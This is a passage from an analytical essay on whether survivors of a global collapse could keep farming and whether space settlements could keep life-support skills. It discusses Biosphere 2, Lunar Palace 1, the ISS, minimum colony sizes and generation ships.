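Rodriguez thinks a collapse would be very unlikely to lead to human extinction within a generation unless nearly everyone had already died. The philosopher William MacAskill is similarly hopeful about recovery in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but he gave guidance on Rodriguez's project, so their opinions are not independent.

She estimates that the world has between one and two billion subsistence farmers, who can already feed themselves. If half of humanity died and only a tenth of the surviving subsistence farmers could carry on, about 50 million people would still be farming. This is the best part of her argument because it doesn't require anyone to learn anything new.

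Rodriguez then argues that survivors would be spread over many places and would not all fail together. Suppose eight million people were left, in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates were independent, the chance of losing all of them would be about one in 3,000 (0.99^800). With 80 groups of 100,000 facing the same odds, the chance would be 45%, though she doubts that such large groups would fail so often.

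She acknowledges that this argument depends mostly on the groups succeeding or failing independently, because a long failure of the climate could ruin them all at once. Her best answer is that disasters seldom affect all regions equally. She cites models of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia in which temperatures fall by 10–30 °C in the Northern Hemisphere but by only 5–10 °C in the Southern Hemisphere and near the equator.

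People who could not farm would have some time to learn. Shops, warehouses and grain stores would still hold food, although Rodriguez calculates that it would last billions of people only a few months to a year. She expects many to die in fighting over it, and the survivors might then live on the rest for one to ten years or more. She guesses that 5–25% of people with no experience of farming, hunting or gathering could get by while they learned. She calls her estimate of supplies very rough and says it uses poor sources.

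They would also have books. To test their usefulness, Rodriguez looked in a popular survival manual for the facts that Henrich says would have saved stranded explorers, and found nearly all of them or a close substitute. But she knew what to look for. Burke and Wills did not know that they needed to roast the nardoo seeds, so they would not have known to look it up. Books would be most useful to people who already farmed a little and could tell which advice suited their soil.

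The survivors' greatest advantage over the first farmers would be their crops, which thousands of years of selection have made productive. Stored grain can serve as seed if nobody has milled it, but hungry people would have to leave some uneaten until planting time. Wheat, rice and beans grown from saved seed mostly resemble their parent plants, while seed saved from hybrid maize gives a more uneven and usually smaller harvest.

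### What rich countries could lose

In Britain and the United States, only one or two in every hundred workers are farmers. They know a great deal about soil, weather and pests, but they work with diesel machinery, manufactured fertiliser, pesticides and seed they buy each year. Few have ever ploughed with an animal, and hardly any animals are trained for it. This is the dangerous sequence from the fur trade on a much larger scale, because the population has grown to a size that only the substitutes for older methods can feed. By common estimates, nearly half the world's people eat food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser.

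Luke Kemp, a historian of collapse, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that people who lived through earlier collapses could often go back to farming, herding or foraging, whereas most people now depend on a global system for nearly everything. Rodriguez would accept much of this, since she expects most people to die in her worse cases. She claims only that enough people would be left to keep farming going. She counts on as few as a tenth of subsistence farmers, because even they might lose some of what they buy or have to flee the land they know.

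A change of climate would make subsistence farmers' knowledge less useful as well as reducing their harvests. Rodriguez names Australia and New Zealand as the most likely places for ordinary farming to continue after a nuclear war, and possibly parts of South America and Central Africa. Few subsistence farmers live in Australia or New Zealand. Most live in Asia and Africa, and a Bangladeshi rice grower's knowledge of planting dates would be of limited use in a much colder year. Rodriguez expects the cold to last a decade at most, so people who had farmed before it would still be alive afterwards, though it might be harder to keep seed alive and uneaten for that long.

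Global warming would last much longer. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* cites an assessment of 16 parts of the climate system that could pass a point beyond which change sustains itself. Six, including the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, are likely to do so at 1.5–2 °C of warming. Farmers would then have to keep adapting for centuries, perhaps without weather forecasts or plant breeders. Farming could feed fewer people as a result, but that is no reason to expect it to become impossible everywhere.

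Farming would very probably survive somewhere after almost any catastrophe that left millions of people alive, but a particular rich country could lose it. If the country's few farmers could not work without fuel, or died in the fighting over food, it might have no working farms left by the time its stored food ran out. Farmers would then have to come from elsewhere to work its land. If 50 million people were still farming and their numbers grew by 1% a year, which is fast for a society without modern medicine, they would take about 400 years to reach the three billion that subsistence farming might support.

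## Life support in a space settlement

People who forgot how to farm might still live by foraging, but people in a settlement on the Moon would have no breathable air outside. If they could no longer renew the air inside, they would all die, and they would have little time to relearn how. In Lunar Palace 1, a sealed test habitat in Beijing, researchers cut the power for two to four hours with four people inside, and carbon dioxide rose by about 250 to 310 parts per million an hour. At that rate it would reach 5%, enough to make people seriously ill, in about a week.

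The four-step argument therefore looks stronger here than it does for canoes or kayaks. A settlement that forgot how to renew its air would fail before it could send out founders who had never learned. In the model, s is close to 100%, but that protects the technique only if another settlement survives to refound the failed one. Alex Tolley, in an essay on ships whose crews would live and die on the way to another star, writes that a loss of technical skills "cannot be allowed", because hardware will fail. That states a need but gives no reason to expect that the crew will meet it.

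### Running the machines and rebuilding them

People running a life-support system check the gas readings, change filters and tend plants every day, and a bad reading usually shows up within hours. Rebuilding a worn-out pump is rarely needed, few people know how to do it, and it may require parts that only a factory on Earth can make. Much as people used fire they could not light, a crew can breathe for years using a machine that nobody on board could build.

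The International Space Station depends heavily on Earth. *Unveiling the System-of-Systems Complexity in Regenerative ECLSS* (Chen, Reuland and colleagues, 2025) describes how the station recovers about 98% of its water, including water from urine, and splits some of it to make oxygen. The crew's solid waste leaves in cargo ships that burn up in the atmosphere. Because the parts are closely linked, a blocked toilet can disrupt the water supply and air quality. One of the station's three toilets was out of use with unresolved faults.

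Controllers in Houston do much of the daily work of running life support. In *Keeping wastewater flowing into tomorrow's coffee* (2025), the astronaut Jonny Kim, while replacing a tank in the water system, explains that controllers operate the system remotely but sometimes need an astronaut to work on it by hand. That same month, NASA described one cosmonaut spending a day on life-support maintenance and plumbing while another unpacked a ship that still held nearly three tons of cargo.

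*Analysis of Historical International Space Station Logistical Mass Delivery* reports that life-support supplies made up 34% of the mass delivered to the station over 878 days, a larger share than food. *Supportability for Beyond Low Earth Orbit Missions*, by Cirillo, Goodliff and colleagues, notes that planned flights bring spare parts and that the Space Shuttle used to carry failed components back to Earth for examination and possible repair. The people who worked out why a part had failed were therefore often on Earth.

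Even on Earth, the ability to make the parts can disappear. The suits that astronauts wear outside the station were designed more than 50 years ago to last 15 years, and only one company maintains them, according to *New Report Finds Performance Decline in Critical Spacesuit Maintenance* from NASA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG). Some of the original suppliers may no longer make the parts or even be in business (NASA OIG, 2026). The OIG found a similar problem with replaceable parts for the station itself, and expected it to get worse if the station keeps operating past 2030 (NASA OIG, 2024).

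A crew on Mars would wait much longer for help. *Supportability Concepts for Crewed Deep Space Exploration* points out that longer isolation makes a failure more likely and increases the need for maintenance. Engineers also can't find every possible failure by experimenting on the station. The station has the only complete recycling life-support system in space, and *Integrated ECLSS Ground Testbed Development and Status for 2025* explains that running that system to study its reliability is impractical because people's lives depend on it.

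### What closed habitats have shown

Biosphere 2 was a sealed building in Arizona, covering 1.27 hectares, with its own farm, rainforest and small ocean. Eight people lived in it for two years from September 1991. *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties* (Dempster, 2008) reports that oxygen fell from the normal 20.9% of the air to about 14.4% in 475 days.

The crew of Biosphere 2 could measure the fall in oxygen but not explain it. "We don't know where all the oxygen has gone," wrote Taber MacCallum (1993), a crew member, in *Biosphere 2 Oxygen and other Questions*. The carbon dioxide that the crew had removed from the air accounted for only about a fifth of the loss. MacCallum suspected the soil, since nothing else in the building seemed big enough to hold 12,000 kilograms of oxygen.

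He was partly right. Microbes in the soil were using up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and giving off carbon dioxide. The bare concrete inside the building absorbed much of the carbon dioxide, so the air contained far less of it than expected from the loss of oxygen.

People noticed the fall in oxygen only because the building was so well sealed that it exchanged less than 10% of its air with the outside each year. Dempster's simulations suggest that a leak of 1% a day would have hidden the problem. Oxygen was disappearing at an average of 0.014 percentage points a day, so with that leak it would have levelled off at about 19.5% (20.9 − 0.014/0.01), as fresh air replaced what the soil used. On the Moon, a leak would make the shortage worse because there is no outside air to replace the lost oxygen.

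By January 1993 the crew were receiving extra oxygen from outside. If the oxygen level had kept falling at its average rate, it would have reached about 11% by the end of the two years, giving them less oxygen in each breath than people get in the world's highest town. Nobody yet knew how to keep such a place in balance, so this was not a case of a forgotten technique. But it shows that feedback about air can be slow and misleading, since the crew ran the system every day for sixteen months without discovering what was wrong with it.

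Lunar Palace 1 kept its air much steadier. *A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 370-day trial there. Two teams of four took turns living inside, for up to 200 days at a time. Oxygen stayed between 20.1% and 21.5%. The habitat recycled all its oxygen and water, grew 73% of its food by dry weight, and recycled 98.2% of its materials overall.

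That balance took skill to maintain. When a team with a higher metabolic rate moved in, carbon dioxide rose above 3,000 parts per million, which slowed the plants' growth and raised the level further. The researchers lowered it by adjusting the plants' hours of light and the rate at which waste fermented. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* reports that in an earlier 105-day trial, the plants could balance the breathing of one man and two women but not that of three men.

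Still, the trial was short, and the crew could get electricity and replacement parts from Beijing. Porterfield, Tulodziecki and colleagues (2025) state in *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics* that no nation has demonstrated a completely closed system. They cite estimates that a habitat of this kind needs four to eight years of operation before it is fully proven. Even eight years would not show whether children born inside could take over running it from the people who built it.

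Porterfield and colleagues also describe how NASA gave up its own programme for growing food and renewing air with plants. After 2004 it cancelled and demolished a test habitat in Houston. China continued the work, drawing on the published plans, while the United States, which had led much of it, fell behind. Porterfield and colleagues want the funding restored, so they have a reason to stress the loss, and NASA had never built a complete working system. But they expect that rebuilding the facilities alone would take several years.

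### How many people would it take?

A settlement that had to manage without Earth would need enough people to do all the work. An engineering estimate from 2020 puts the minimum for Mars at 110, based on the hours of work that survival requires and the hours people have. It assumes that sleeping, eating, washing and resting take up about 42% of everyone's time, and it deducts a quarter of the remainder for children and others who can do less work. It concludes that about 31% of the settlers' total time is left for producing air, water, food and energy, mining and manufacturing, building, raising children and caring for the sick. Those deductions would leave about 44% (0.583 × 0.75), so on the estimate's own assumptions the minimum should be lower than 110.

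Each person in a larger group has less work to do because people can share equipment. In the estimate, making oxygen in a group of n people takes each person 1/n^0.7 of the time it would take someone living alone. For 110 people, that is about one twenty-seventh. Being in a larger group saves each person much less time on picking fruit, since more people eat more fruit. If people can spend 31% of their time on the work, 110 people are just enough to do it all. About half of the work is social, such as raising children and health care.

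The estimate includes time for teaching, but it doesn't test whether so few people could keep all the necessary knowledge. It assumes they could make spacesuits and solar cells from local materials, without computers or robots. It mentions loss of know-how as one way a small society could collapse, but doesn't work out how likely that is.

About 80 of the 110 people would be workers. Even if all 80 learned the same skill, by Henrich's formula they could sustain it only if its difficulty, α/β, was below about 5. The limit is 7.3 for the 800 learners he assumed for Tasmania. In practice, each skill would have far fewer than 80 learners. Manuals and videos would help a great deal but, as at the TriStar factory, would not replace practice.

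In *Import Substitution Is a Harsh Mistress* (2021), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that a self-sufficient colony would have to reproduce a whole industrial economy in miniature. Its market would be so small that each industry might have only one producer. A fire in the only valve workshop could then kill everyone who knew how to make valves and destroy their tools.

Readly (2023) reports a smaller estimate of the minimum population, from a simulation by researchers at George Mason University and elsewhere in which only 22 people were needed to keep a Mars settlement going. The simulation looked at which personality types cope best with a long stay, so it doesn't show whether 22 people could preserve techniques such as making solar cells.

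### A ship with nobody behind it

A generation ship, whose passengers' descendants would complete the journey, is the clearest example of a single isolated settlement. Tolley discusses Project Hyperion, a competition to design a ship that would carry between 500 and 1,500 people for 250 years, or about ten generations. Tolley traces this population range to research on genetic diversity, so it is not an estimate of how many people could preserve the ship's techniques.

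The ship would need far better recycling than anyone has achieved. Tolley estimates that one person needs two tonnes of supplies a year, so 1,000 people would need 500,000 tonnes over the whole voyage. Even if the ship recycled 98% of this, it would have to carry 10,000 tonnes to replace losses. By contrast, Tolley quotes an estimate that a colony orbiting the Earth could probably operate without support for only three or four months.

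Suppose a ship depends on 100 rarely used techniques and has a 0.1% chance of losing each one in any generation. Over ten generations, it has a 37% chance of keeping all 100 (0.999^1,000). Some losses would be harmless because the crew could find another way to do the job. But if one proved fatal, nothing would survive, because no other ship would be there to take over.

Novelists have imagined such losses since the 1940s. Centauri Dreams' *Good Eating* recounts Robert Heinlein's *Orphans of the Sky*, in which a mutiny kills most of the people who know how to run the ship. Their descendants forget that they are on a ship and operate its machinery as a religious ritual. A ritual could preserve daily operation well, as strict rules preserved the long soaking of cassava. But it would be little use when an unfamiliar part broke, so the story works only if the machinery hardly ever needs such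 a repair.

### Many settlements in contact

Several settlements that could reach one another would be much safer as a group, as long as their failures were independent. If there were 20, each with a 2% chance per generation of a fatal loss, one would fail every two or three generations on average. People from the others could move into the empty habitat, repair it and start again.

Some people see preserving knowledge as a reason to settle space. Slate Star Codex's *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019) proposes separate, self-sufficient colonies in which a few thousand people might preserve knowledge and technology through a catastrophe on Earth. Selection could also favour colonies that are good at founding others. Hanson's *Burning the cosmic commons* (1998) uses this kind of argument to predict how colonists would behave at the frontier of interstellar settlement, specifically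 where they would go and how long they would stay before moving on.

Radio would make forgetting less dangerous than it was for the Inughuit, who had to wait for visitors to teach them. A message takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a settlement that had lost a technique could get instructions the same day. But a spare part would take months to arrive, and launch opportunities come only about every 26 months. The settlement could use the instructions only if it had the tools, the materials and enough stored oxygen to last until the repair was finished.

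Settlements may lose the technique of making parts long before anyone runs short of air. Suppose an oxygen pump lasts 15 years, and a settlement has one running and two in store. It can live normally for up to 45 years after its last pump-maker dies. During that time, knowing how to make pumps gives a settlement no survival advantage, so selection does not preserve the technique, and the settlement may found others where nobody has ever made a pump. If all the settlements buy their pumps from one factory on Earth, they could all lose the technique in the same few decades. A war that stopped the supply ships would then threaten all of them.

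A settlement could guard against this by building a new pump every few years, even with plenty in storage, so that young people learned how before anyone's life depended on it. Simeulue's false alarms gave people similar practice at running uphill. But building pumps takes far more work, and a settlement with barely enough people to survive would have hardly any hours to spare for making things it did not yet need.
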